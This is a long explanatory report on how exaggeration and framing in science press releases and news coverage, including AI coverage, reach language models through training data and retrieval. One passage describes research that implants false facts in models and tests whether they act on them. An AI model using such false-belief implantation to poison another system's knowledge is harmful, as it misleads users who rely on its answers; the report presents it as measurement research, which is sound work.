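# How press-release science journalism shapes what language models believe about technology risk

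## What is press-release science journalism, and what counts as a belief in a language model?

Press-release science journalism is news about research that reporters write mainly from material supplied by people with a stake in the research. A press release is a text that a university, journal, company or agency issues to get news coverage of its own work. It usually includes quotations and often pictures, and reporters may add a great deal to it or almost nothing. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text that include such stories, and many also look up news pages while answering a question. A press officer's choice of words can therefore affect what a chatbot says, perhaps years later, about whether a technology is dangerous.

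Researchers publish a study, and a press officer summarises it in a release. A reporter turns the release into a news story, which other outlets copy or reword without adding evidence. These stories then enter a training corpus (the body of text from which a model learns) or turn up in a web search, and the model composes an answer. A claim can change at each step. The study's own abstract may overstate its data. The press officer may drop a condition such as "in mice", the reporter may make the claim stronger in the headline, and an outlet that reprints the story may cut the closing paragraphs along with any caveat in them. The corpus may include the news coverage but not the study, which is often behind a paywall. The model may then merge several accounts into a statement that none of them contained. Researchers have measured some of these steps separately, but no known study follows claims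 about technology risk through all of them, so statements about the whole process rest partly on inference.

### How a release reaches reporters

Press releases range from plain promotion to text that already has the form of a finished news item, according to *Science News Agencies in science communication* by Batista de Oliveira, Hafiz and colleagues. Press officers commonly send them through a distribution service. EurekAlert!, run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, opened in 1996 and had published 455,703 releases by the end of February 2021. Institutions pay it up to $4,725 a year. AlphaGalileo, its European counterpart, reaches more than 7,000 journalists on a similar model. The UK's Science Media Centre instead sends reporters comments from outside scientists on new studies. In Brazil, the BORI agency has freelance journalists write some of its releases to a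 template that includes how the researchers did the work and how it changes existing knowledge.

Many releases go out under embargo. Reporters see the paper and the release early but agree to publish nothing before a time the journal or conference sets. EurekAlert! (2018) lets institutions post embargoed releases up to two weeks ahead if the journal agrees, though the *Science* family of journals allows only four days. Reporters who break an embargo can lose their access, according to Science Media Centre Spain. Once the embargo ends, EurekAlert! opens the release to everyone, so it can presumably reach a training corpus without passing through a newsroom.

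Embargoes are usually defended because they give reporters time to understand a paper and consult outside experts, but they don't oblige reporters to spend that time on checking. In *Embargoed Science*, Kiernan surveyed 25 US daily newspapers and interviewed reporters, and concluded that the system encourages "pack journalism", in which everyone covers the same few papers uncritically. Batista de Oliveira and colleagues cite a comparison of British and Dutch newspapers in which only 7% of articles derived from press releases contained an original quotation.

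Reporters need a filter, because the citation database Scopus takes in about 5,500 papers a day, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Science highlighted by journalism*. The article also describes a German study of 715 papers that journals had promoted in embargo emails. Those papers did up to ten times better in the mainstream media than other papers from the same journals. But editors had picked them because they expected interest, so the gap overstates the emails' effect.

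Alex, Ji and Flad (2025), in *Regional disparities in US media coverage of archaeology research*, allowed for some of this selection. They examined 1,155 archaeology papers from seven journals. Of the papers with a release on EurekAlert!, 71% received coverage from at least one of 15 US news sources, compared with 22% of those without. After adjusting for journal, year, region and period, they obtained an odds ratio (the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another) of between 4.09 and 4.31. The paper itself overstates this result by describing it as the factor by which a release increased the likelihood of coverage. A 22% chance corresponds to odds of about 0.28. Multiplying those odds by 4.2 gives about 1.2, or a 55% chance, which is two and a half times the original chance rather than four times.

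The direction of the result is more certain than its size. *Effective communications strategies to increase the impact of environmental health research*, an analysis of 273 studies, also found that a press release was by far the most important factor in media attention. Both analyses are observational, and press officers presumably choose papers that would have attracted some coverage anyway.

### Why newsrooms use releases

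In 1982 the communication scholar Oscar Gandy described press releases, briefings and similar material as an "information subsidy". The supplier pays part of the cost of producing news, and the newsroom gets cheap copy that carries the supplier's message. The subsidy is worth more when staff are overworked. In a Cardiff University report, *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues found that the number of journalists on UK national newspapers had stayed roughly constant over two decades while the amount of copy they produced had tripled.

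The same project produced the best-known count of how much news draws on agency copy and public relations (PR) material. Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008), in *A Compromised Fourth Estate?*, searched for such material behind each of 2,207 newspaper items and 402 broadcast items. The sample covered domestic news from two weeks of 2006 in the *Guardian*, *Independent*, *Times*, *Daily Telegraph* and *Daily Mail*, and in radio and television bulletins.

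| Origin of the item | Newspapers | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly or mainly agency copy or other media | 49% | 27% |
| Wholly or mainly PR material | 19% | 17% |
| Wholly or mainly either of these | 60% | 34% |
| No discernible ready-made content | 12% | 18% |

The first two rows overlap because PR material often reaches newspapers through the agencies. Of the 259 stories that appeared to come wholly from PR, 47% closely matched agency copy. Readers had little chance of noticing this, since newspapers credited only 1% of stories directly to an agency. Health had the highest share of stories based wholly or mainly on PR, at 37%. In one case, the *Daily Mail* reproduced a drug company's release about a hay fever vaccine without adding original material.

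These figures cover general domestic news in one country twenty years ago, with no separate figure for science or technology, so they cannot be used as a current rate. They are a minimum even for 2006, because Lewis and colleagues counted PR only where they could find the original material. Another 13% of newspaper items looked like PR but had no traceable source.

This practice has since become known as churnalism, meaning news written mainly from press releases or agency copy, with little reporting added. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) credit the term to Davies (2008) and measure copying between outlets using more recent data. Their software matched 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 to a near-identical article elsewhere. This figure is also a lower bound, because the sample omits many of the matching articles and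 the software misses reworded copies. In a labelled subset, most of the copying they identified came from news agencies, shared ownership and syndication, and only 8 of 150 pairs directly reproduced the same release or statement.

Some newsrooms have since handed part of the rewriting to language models. At the regional publisher Newsquest, 36 "AI-assisted" reporters use software to turn press releases into stories and then check the results, according to Maher's *Newsquest now employing 36 'AI-assisted reporters'*. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Cleveland newsroom where reporters can forward a release to an AI rewrite desk. The publisher Reach uses a tool called Guten to reword stories for its other titles, according to King's College London's *Local newspapers at risk of becoming zombie titles as local content disappears*.

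In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran a detector over 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025. It flagged 9.1% of all the articles, and 16.1% of the science and technology articles, as at least partly AI-written. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated that language models had written or substantially modified about 24% of the text of corporate press releases on one distribution platform by September 2024. These figures depend on statistical detection, which cannot show what the software contributed to a given text, but they suggest that models now learn partly from news that earlier models helped to write.

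### Exaggeration, framing and plain error

An invented study helps distinguish the several ways a news story can mislead. Suppose engineers test 200 home batteries of a new design and 200 of an older one in a hot laboratory. Six of the new batteries and twelve of the old ones overheat, but none catch fire.

Exaggeration is a claim stronger or broader than the one in the study. The headline "New battery ends fire risk in the home" exaggerates because the engineers observed no fires in either group and did no tests in a home. Framing is the choice of which aspects of a subject to stress. A story that reports six overheated batteries and leaves out the older design contains only true statements, but its readers will probably conclude that the new battery is more dangerous. A plain error is a factual mistake with no slant behind it, such as printing "60 batteries" instead of "six batteries".

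Exaggeration often starts in the press release. In one sample of releases from 20 British universities, 40% contained exaggerated advice. Errors can also enter whenever the text is rewritten, and AI tools may add more. Russell and colleagues found invented claims far more often in the articles their detector flagged as AI-generated than in the rest.

Framing is harder to catch than a wrong number or an inflated claim, which a reader can find by comparing the story with the study sentence by sentence. Every sentence of the story about six overheated batteries would pass that check. Framing also comes from the choice of which stories to cover. Alex and colleagues note from earlier research that science journalism tends to favour "firsts", superlatives and breakthroughs over replication and gradual progress. Coverage as a whole can give a lopsided picture of a field even if each article is accurate.

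### How news enters a model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a large corpus. For each token in the corpus, the training program computes a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over the whole corpus.

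The penalty depends only on the text, so it is the same for a true sentence and a false one if the model predicted them equally well. Ten reprints of one press release count ten times unless the developers have removed the duplicates. The finished model also has no reliable record of what it learned from each document.

Post-training comes after pretraining and shapes how the model answers, including whether it hedges, refuses or presents two sides of a dispute. Developers might give the model example answers to imitate, or reward the responses that human raters prefer. A model can learn to add "experts disagree" to a claim it picked up in pretraining and still rely on that claim elsewhere.

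In retrieval, software fetches documents related to a user's question, often through a web search, and adds them to the model's prompt, the text the model responds to. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so the documents affect only the answers given while they remain in the prompt. A single press release can therefore influence an answer in two ways: through old coverage the model learned from in training, and through a page fetched for that question.

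### What counts as a belief

In this report, a model's belief is a claim that the model asserts and relies on consistently across differently worded questions and tasks. This definition doesn't depend on whether the model has experiences.

The simplest measure of a model's belief is the probability it gives a claim. A researcher can ask the model how likely the claim is, or present the claim and read off the probability that the model assigns to "true" as its next word. These two probabilities can differ, and the form of the question greatly affects the result. Metales and colleagues showed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a single report of each of 80 false claims about invented people. The model accepted 64% of the claims when it had to choose between true and false, and 11% when it could also answer "unsure".

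A second check is to reword the claim. If a model agrees that home batteries are a serious fire hazard, and agrees just as readily that they are not, the researcher has measured a tendency to agree rather than a belief about batteries.

The most demanding test is whether the model uses the claim when nobody asks about it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed such tests in *Believe It or Not* for models in which they had implanted false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety protocols in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also had a second model argue against the false fact over four turns of conversation, and examined whether the first model's internal activity on the false fact resembled its activity on true statements.

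Such tests can give conflicting results. One model that had learned a false law of gravity applied it to physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. The scores also leave out some uncertainty, because Slocum and colleagues dropped answers that were too ambiguous to grade.

A common objection is that none of this amounts to belief. A person who believes something is committed to its being true, whereas a model produces likely continuations of text and will argue either side of a question if prompted. Some philosophers would add that belief requires consciousness, or at least contact with the world beyond text. Others require less. Daniel Dennett, whose work Slocum and colleagues draw on, held that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs to it.

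The practical reply to this objection is that researchers measure dispositions, which affect users whether or not they count as beliefs. If a model's code sets an oven 100 degrees too high, the cake burns even if the model believed nothing. Similarly, a homeowner who asks a model about batteries will act on the answer. The objection still applies to careless measurement. If a model's answers describe a technology as dangerous under one wording of a question and safe under another, the model has no stable disposition, and researchers who used only the first wording would wrongly credit it with a belief.

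## How much exaggeration begins in press releases?

Scientists often blame reporters when a news story goes further than the research behind it. Until 2014 there was little evidence on whether the scientists were right, because few analysts had compared the story, the press release and the paper. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared all three. It covered the 462 releases on published health-related research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, together with the papers and 668 print and online news stories. A second person recoded about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first coder 91% of the time.

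The coders looked for three kinds of exaggeration, each measured against the paper. For advice, they graded each text on a four-level scale: no advice, implicit advice, explicit advice to someone other than the public (such as doctors), and explicit advice to the reader. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if its strongest advice ranked above the paper's.

The coders assessed causal claims only where researchers had observed a correlation without running an experiment. Such a correlation doesn't establish cause, since people who drink more wine, for example, may get more cancer because of some other habit that drinkers share. The coders ranked the wording on a seven-point scale, with "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" near the bottom, "might increase cancer risk" higher up, and "increases cancer risk" at the top. They compared the headline and first two sentences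 of each release and story with the paper's abstract and discussion.

The last kind of exaggeration concerned research on animals, cells or computer simulations. A release about a study of stress in pregnant mice would count if its main statement was about pregnant women and the paper drew no conclusion about them.

| Kind of exaggeration | Share of releases | Share of stories, if the release exaggerated | Share of stories, if it did not | Odds ratio |
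|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Cause inferred from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Humans inferred from non-human research | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

The odds ratio for causal claims can be worked out from the two percentages to its left. Where 81% of stories exaggerate, the odds are 0.81 divided by 0.19, or 4.26. Where 18% do, the odds are 0.18 divided by 0.82, or 0.22. Dividing 4.26 by 0.22 gives 19.4, close to the 19.7 that Sumner and colleagues report and round to 20. The share of stories that exaggerate, however, is only four and a half times as high. The odds ratio is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 7.6 to 51.

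The published counts also allow an estimate of how much of the exaggerated news began in a release, which is different from the rates in the table. Of the 261 stories about correlational research, 92 followed a release with an exaggerated causal claim and 169 followed one without. At the rates in the table, about 75 of the 92 and 30 of the 169 exaggerated, so roughly 70% of the exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release. The same calculation gives about 76% for advice and 86% for inference to humans.

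If exaggerated releases caused the exaggeration in the news, accurate releases would have prevented a little over half of the exaggerated causal claims. Reporters still exaggerated in 18% of stories when the release did not. At that rate, about 47 of the 261 stories would have contained exaggerated claims, instead of 105.

Scientists share responsibility for this exaggeration with press officers, since they usually help draft a university's releases and approve them before they go out. In a preliminary survey by Sumner and colleagues, a surprising number of scientists said that their own releases went beyond what the science justified.

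Judging a press release against its paper hides any exaggeration in the paper itself, because a release that repeats an unjustified claim counts as accurate. Such claims are common. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, examined 168 papers with correlational evidence and estimated that 40% already made causal claims. Some papers are overcautious, so a release can also be counted as exaggerated when its stronger claim is right. Few of the releases gave reasons for their stronger wording, however, so a reader could not have told which ones were right.

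### Journals, caveats and a repeat of the study

Journals issue releases too, and theirs exaggerated less than universities' did. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, applied the same coding to 534 releases from 2011 by the *Lancet*, the *BMJ*, *Science*, *Nature* and four of *Nature*'s sister journals. They found exaggerated advice in 23% and exaggerated causal claims in 21%. Authors usually have less say in a journal's release than in a university's, so the difference does not fit many scientists' assumption that authors restrain press officers. It may be because a few elite journals have a regular place in newsroom diaries and compete less for attention than universities do.

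About 80% of news stories exaggerated a causal claim when the journal's press release had done so, compared with 26% when it had not. The 80% figure is similar to the one for university releases. The link was weaker for advice, which 46% of stories exaggerated when the release had and 25% when it had not.

Sumner and colleagues combined the journal and university releases to study caveats, which are sentences that limit a claim, such as a warning that people with high vitamin D levels may be healthier in general. Only 14% of releases on correlational research had one. When a release had a caveat about cause, 46% of stories carried one too, compared with 10% when it didn't. Press officers may nevertheless leave caveats out because they expect reporters to ignore them. Reporters might pay less attention to caveats if every release had one. Exaggeration was about as common in releases with caveats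 as in those without, so a reader who sees only the headline can get the exaggeration without the caveat.

*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the university study with 348 releases from the first halves of 2014 and 2015. The result for causal claims was almost the same as before, with exaggeration in 82% of stories when the release exaggerated and 16% when it didn't. The result for exaggerated inference to humans was also similar (72% against 9%), but the share of releases containing it had fallen from 36% to 21%, probably because most of the universities had by then signed an agreement to mention animal research openly. Some press officers had previously avoided mentioning the animals so as not to draw attention to their laboratories.

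The result for advice did not replicate. Stories contained exaggerated advice slightly less often after an exaggerated release (49%) than after the others (60%), a difference that could be due to chance. Bratton and colleagues suspect that the definition of exaggerated advice is the problem. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a responsible reporter may add that readers shouldn't overindulge, and this counts as exaggeration because the paper gave no such advice. The 40% figure for exaggerated advice in university releases is therefore the least reliable of the 2014 figures.

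### Whether releases cause the exaggeration in the news

These studies all coded texts after publication, so they cannot rule out that press officers and reporters exaggerate independently. Both might overstate a paper on a popular food in the same way, for example, even if the reporter never opened the release. That is hard to believe of newsrooms that take quotations and whole paragraphs from releases, but only an experiment can measure how much the release itself contributes.

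Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomised trial with nine British press offices at universities, journals and research funders. The offices sent in 312 health-related releases shortly before issuing them, and the researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. For one group, they suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, such as "may increase cancer risk" for a correlation and "increases cancer risk" for an experiment. For another, they suggested adding a statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group received both suggestions, and the control group received only an irrelevant word change, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could accept, edit or reject any suggestion. Coders who did not know which group each release belonged to then examined 2,257 news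 stories.

Adams and colleagues analysed the results in two ways. An intention-to-treat analysis compares releases by the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not the press office took the suggestion. An as-treated analysis compares releases by their final wording, regardless of assignment.

| Feature of the news story | Intention-to-treat: suggestion made v not made | As-treated: feature in the release v not in it |
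|---|---|---|
| Headline matches the evidence | 56% v 52% | 60% v 32% |
| Main claim matches the evidence | 62% v 60% | 67% v 39% |
| Statement about cause and effect | 15% v 10% | 20% v under 1% |

The intention-to-treat differences are small because the groups ended up with similar releases. Of the 144 releases due to receive suggestions on wording, 55 already matched the evidence and 30 made no causal claim. The researchers suggested changes to the main claim in the other 59, and the press offices accepted 35. Most releases in the comparison groups were cautious without prompting. Among releases on observational studies, 82% of the main claims in those groups had suitably cautious wording, compared with 91% in the groups that received suggestions.

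This contrast could have had only a small effect on the news, as a rough calculation shows. In the as-treated analysis, a well-worded main claim in the release was associated with a rise of 28 percentage points in the news. If the release caused all of that rise, improving nine releases in every hundred would lift the news figure by about 2.5 points, and the trial found a rise of two. Statements about cause and effect appeared in 40% of final releases in the groups offered them and 17% in the others. Multiplying that 23-point gap by the as-treated difference of about 20 points predicts a rise of just under five points, and the observed rise was five. The weak intention-to-treat result is therefore what one would expect if releases strongly influence the news, but a trial with so little contrast could not have ruled out a much weaker influence.

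Only the intention-to-treat comparison preserves randomisation, so it supports a causal conclusion about offering suggestions to press offices. In that comparison, only the difference in headlines was statistically significant. Even that result is odd, because the rise came from the group that received both suggestions, where 62% of headlines matched the evidence. In the group that received suggestions on wording alone, 49% did, slightly below the control group's 52%.

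The as-treated comparison addresses the more useful question of what happens when a release is worded differently, but it is open to the same objection as the earlier studies, that careful press officers may handle different papers from careless ones. This objection is weakest for the statements about cause and effect. If the papers themselves had prompted reporters to write such statements, some should have appeared after releases that lacked them, and almost none did.

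Reporters can also stop some exaggerations. British and Dutch health stories that quoted no independent expert were two and a half times as likely to contain exaggeration as those that quoted one, according to the European Science-Media Hub's *Why hype in press releases is ineffective and how to fix it* (2022). Consulting an expert may not explain the whole difference, since a reporter with time to call one probably also has time to read the paper.

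### Whether press offices became more careful

The 2014 study attracted wide attention among press officers, and Bratton and colleagues tested whether press releases changed afterwards. They compared releases from the first half of 2014 and the first half of 2015, issued by the same 20 universities and by the *BMJ*, which had published the study in December 2014. They removed references to the year so the coders could not tell which period a text came from.

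This time they counted only "can cause" and direct statements of cause as exaggeration, because readers do not consistently rank "may", "linked to" and "associated with" by strength. They also excluded papers that already made a causal claim, which left 98 releases. The share with an exaggerated causal claim fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015.

The fall in exaggerated releases from 28% to 13% may not mean much. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.03 to 6.97, which only just excludes no change. A similar analysis of the 2011 releases had given 19%, between the two later figures, and 2014 may have been a bad year. Exaggeration in the news fell from 30% to 20%, which was not statistically significant. Bratton and colleagues point out that a large fall in the news was never likely. About 70% of stories exaggerate when the release does and 15% when it doesn't, so the drop in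 releases should reduce exaggeration in the news only from about 30% to 22%.

Other evidence also suggests improvement. In the randomised trial, more than 30% of draft releases on observational studies contained an explicit caveat about cause before the researchers suggested anything, up from under 10% in 2014 and 2015. The press offices had volunteered for the trial, though, and may have been more careful than most. *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases* (Yu, 2020) used software to detect exaggerated causal claims and found them in 22% of releases on observational studies. The rate had fallen slightly over ten years, and universities exaggerated one and a half times as often as journals.

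A more recent study, *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases* (Eagle and Sherry, 2026), compared 61 press releases on one brain disease, chronic traumatic encephalopathy, with the abstracts of the papers. The disease is found in people who have suffered repeated blows to the head, and it has had heavy coverage because of former American football players. Each causal term received a score of 0 for words such as "associated", 1 for words such as "suggests" or "linked", and 2 for words such as "causes", "reduces" or "effect". The average was 0.74 for the abstracts and 0.96 for the releases. The release had the higher score in 39 of the 61 pairs, while eight releases were clearly more cautious than their abstracts.

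Scoring single words is much cruder than the hand coding used in the earlier studies. "Effect" scores two points even in "had no effect". The release with the largest gap in the sample contained only one word from the list, while the paper's abstract contained two. The reviewers also knew who had written each text, and more than half of the releases came from Boston University. The study did not count news stories and has no comparable earlier figure, so it cannot show whether practice has got better or worse. But it does suggest that releases about a frightening subject still commonly used stronger wording than the papers did.

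### Whether exaggeration wins coverage

Press officers have a motive to exaggerate if they believe it gets a study into the news. In the 2014 study, 57% of releases with an exaggerated causal claim led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others. The gap was also about seven points for exaggerated advice and for exaggerated inference to humans. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the confidence interval for causal claims was −9 to +22 points.

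Among the journal releases, those with exaggerated causal claims received coverage more often than the others (66% against 49%), but those with exaggerated advice received it less often (34% against 53%). For causal claims in both samples combined, 60% of the exaggerated releases and 49% of the others received coverage. Bratton and colleagues found almost no difference for causal claims in the 2014 and 2015 releases, but they also describe a Dutch study of 129 releases in which news outlets were about one and a half times as likely to pick up the exaggerated ones. The common statement that exaggeration brings no extra coverage is therefore too strong. On this evidence, a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

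These comparisons could also fail to show a benefit of exaggeration if press officers exaggerate dull research most. Bratton and colleagues summarise an experiment that avoids this problem. Trainee journalists judged the newsworthiness of releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither affected their choices, and the reasons they gave most often were the topic's appeal and the likely audience size. Working editors under pressure might choose differently.

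Caveats do not seem to reduce news coverage. Among the combined university and journal releases, 63% of those with a caveat about cause received coverage, compared with 47% of those without. In the randomised trial, coverage was also higher with caveats in the as-treated analysis (66% against 52%), but not in the intention-to-treat analysis (53% against 56%). It would therefore be unwise to promise press officers that caveats attract reporters.

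People may believe that exaggeration brings coverage partly because they confuse the effect of exaggerating a press release with the effect of issuing one. Alex and colleagues found that archaeology papers with a release on EurekAlert! got more coverage than those without, but they did not score the wording of the releases, so a sober release may get as much coverage as an exaggerated one.

Even the effect of a release on coverage is uncertain, because prestige also attracts coverage. In the same sample, US news sources covered 98% of the archaeology papers in *Nature* but 18% of those in the specialist journal *Antiquity*. A *Nature* paper on a supposed 130,000-year-old site in California had no release on EurekAlert! but was among the most widely covered in the sample. Alex and colleagues adjusted for the journal but not for the prestige of the authors' universities.

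*A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) examined 20.9 million papers from all fields, of which mainstream outlets had covered 3.3%. The 50 top-ranked universities produced 21% of the papers and received 43% of the mainstream coverage. University rank still strongly predicted coverage after the researchers accounted for a paper's citations and novelty. Leading universities presumably also have the largest press offices, so some of the coverage that seems to result from a press release may result from the university's name.

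Most measurements of exaggeration come from health research, and nearly all the releases came from universities and journals. Companies that sell a technology have other motives, and their rates could be higher or lower. The coding would also need changes, because engineering claims seldom rest on a correlation between a habit and a disease. The nearest equivalent is probably the step from animals, cells or simulations to people. For example, a press officer might describe a laboratory test of a battery as if it showed what happens in homes. The coding also measures how strong a claim is, not whether it is alarming or reassuring. "Wine causes cancer" and "wine prevents cancer" count equally, so these rates cannot show whether press releases make a technology sound more dangerous or safer than it is.

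## How does the news portray the risks of AI and other technologies?

No known study has compared technology news with the press releases and papers behind it, as Sumner and colleagues did for health. Researchers have relied mostly on content analysis, in which people or software sort a sample of published articles by topic, tone or the sources quoted. This shows what reaches readers but not where a claim became stronger, because the analysts don't compare each article with the original study or announcement. Most of the recent work is about AI.

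### Who supplies the news about AI

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about a company's announcement, initiative or product, such as a smartphone, running shoe or sex robot. Industry supplied 33% of the individual sources and universities about 17%.

The Oxford Internet Institute's release announcing this study, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), changed the second finding from a share of sources to a share of articles. It stated that a third of articles were based on industry sources. The two shares can differ because an article can have several sources. If every article quoted an executive, a professor and a minister, industry would supply a third of the sources but appear in all of the articles.

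University scientists who appear in AI news often have company ties. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted news mentions of the 150 most cited AI academics in each of Britain and the United States. The 16% with an industry affiliation received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. Company publicity may explain part of this gap, but companies also hire academics who are already famous. In interviews, some British technology journalists firmly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did so regularly. Some also admitted taking quotations from releases or from other outlets' articles.

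*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether the health findings carry over. The study compared 2,254 US news articles with 634 EurekAlert! releases about uses of language models in health, all from December 2022 to December 2024, and used GPT-4o-mini to label the risks each text mentioned. Risks to the quality of information, such as invented facts or biased answers, appeared in 79% of the news articles and 57% of the releases. On average, the news was roughly neutral in tone and the releases were positive. News articles also placed the subject in a wider social or political context more often (31.5% against 12.7%).

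Reporters as a group therefore seem to add risks that press officers leave out. But the articles were not matched to the releases, so many of them were presumably about jobs, products or regulation rather than the studies in the releases. A reporter who rewrote a release about a diagnostic tool might still have added no risks. The software's labels were also imperfect, with an F1 score of 0.74 on a sample that people had checked. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases the software found with the share of its labels that were right.

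### Why some studies find hype and others find caution

Most of the earlier research describes AI coverage as favourable. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage evaluated AI positively and emphasised economics. Earlier work summarised by Zhou and colleagues found that coverage of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules, also focused more on benefits than on risks. For some technologies, the balance changed over time.

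*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) seems to contradict this picture, since it describes the coverage in three leading US newspapers as cautious. The sample was 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Three graduate students coded whether each article gave more prominence to AI's benefits or its drawbacks, and whether the people quoted had a stake in the product under discussion. University researchers developing a system counted as having a stake, even if it wasn't commercial.

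| Articles | Number | Mainly costs | Mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post* | 48 | 50% | 29% |
| *New York Times* | 60 | 43% | 38% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 100 | 27% | 58% |
| Quoting only people with a stake | 52 | 21% | 71% |
| Quoting people with a stake and others | 115 | 32% | 46% |
| Quoting nobody with a stake | 41 | 71% | 12% |
| All articles | 208 | 37% | 46% |

Overall, the articles covered benefits more than costs, so "cautious" describes their language rather than their balance. Few articles made grand promises, and more expressed disappointment, for example over IBM's Watson system. The lead for benefits also depends on the sample, almost half of which came from the *Wall Street Journal*. If the three newspapers counted equally, the averages would be about 42% for benefits and 40% for costs.

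The large difference between 71% and 12% in the last column doesn't show that the choice of sources changed the tone, because a story's subject could account for both. A story about a new product naturally quotes its makers, while a story about a wrongful arrest naturally quotes critics. Reporters can also be critical without quoting a critic. In the *New York Times*, 38% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake still emphasised costs, usually because the journalist raised the objections. In the *Wall Street Journal*, the figure was 7%.

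The findings also depend on what counts as a cost. By far the most common cost, mentioned in 53% of the articles, was that AI doesn't work well enough. Only 9% mentioned an unforeseen or runaway risk, and five of the 208 mentioned massive job losses. An article that calls AI systems "clunky and erratic" therefore counts as negative, although it might reassure a reader worried about machines taking over. The cost category mixes two opposite messages about risk, that AI is too weak and that it is too powerful.

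The British and American findings are compatible because a reporter can get a story from a company and still criticise its product. The 2018 researchers recorded what prompted an article and who appeared in it, whereas Vicsek and colleagues also recorded which side of the subject it stressed. Three-quarters of the American articles (155 of 208) quoted someone from a company, so those newspapers depended on industry too.

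The portrayal of AI also depends on the period studied. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles published in the six months before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and the six months after it. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the *Daily Mail*, Fox News and the *Times of India*. After the launch, coverage rose tenfold, and sentences about AI more often described danger. Studies of later coverage suggest that fear remained prominent. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* describes a move away from early optimism in established US media, with fears about disinformation, job losses, bias, environmental costs and human extinction. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) reports that North American coverage stresses caution more than coverage elsewhere does, and links much of the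 difference to its more negative tone.

Two studies of AI coverage in Brazil show how much the method can affect the conclusion. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News*, used software to group 3,560 articles from 13 popular outlets by their vocabulary. Two-thirds fell under economics or products, and the largest single topic was the use of AI at work. João Magalhães and Rik Smit instead analysed how AI was discussed in the Brazilian newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* and in one American and one Dutch paper. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found frequent comparisons with nuclear weapons and a shared assumption that AI's spread was inevitable. The two studies cover mostly different months, but they could disagree even about the same articles. Counting topics gives a routine phone launch the same weight as a long essay on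 the end of civilisation, while analysing arguments gives the launch very little.

Vicsek and colleagues' findings also appeared in a press release, Corvinus University of Budapest's *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI's future* (2026), whose headline continues "as much as the technology itself". But the researchers had coded newspaper articles, and did not measure AI's future or anyone's expectations of it. They cite theories that expectations steer investment, but their data did not test this. Together with the misreported figure from 2018, this headline shows that press releases about technology can change a study's claims, as health releases do, though two examples can't show how often this happens.

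### Which harms of AI the news reports

So many news articles now cover AI that classifying them by hand is impractical. The European Commission's research service gathered 293,729 mainstream articles on generative AI from January 2022 to July 2025 (JRC, 2025). The largest studies of AI's harms in the news therefore use a language model to classify articles.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, searched GDELT, a database of online news, for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 containing any of 40 terms related to AI. They covered six countries and used a list of established outlets to exclude aggregators and press-release distributors. Their program could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles on the filtered list (31,252), because many of the others had disappeared or were behind a paywall. OpenAI's GPT-4o then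 picked out articles that described an effect of AI and summarised each negative effect, which produced 36,793 harms from 12,385 articles. The model also assigned each harm to one of seven categories, with an F1 score of 0.90 when compared with the researchers' own labels for 300 harms.

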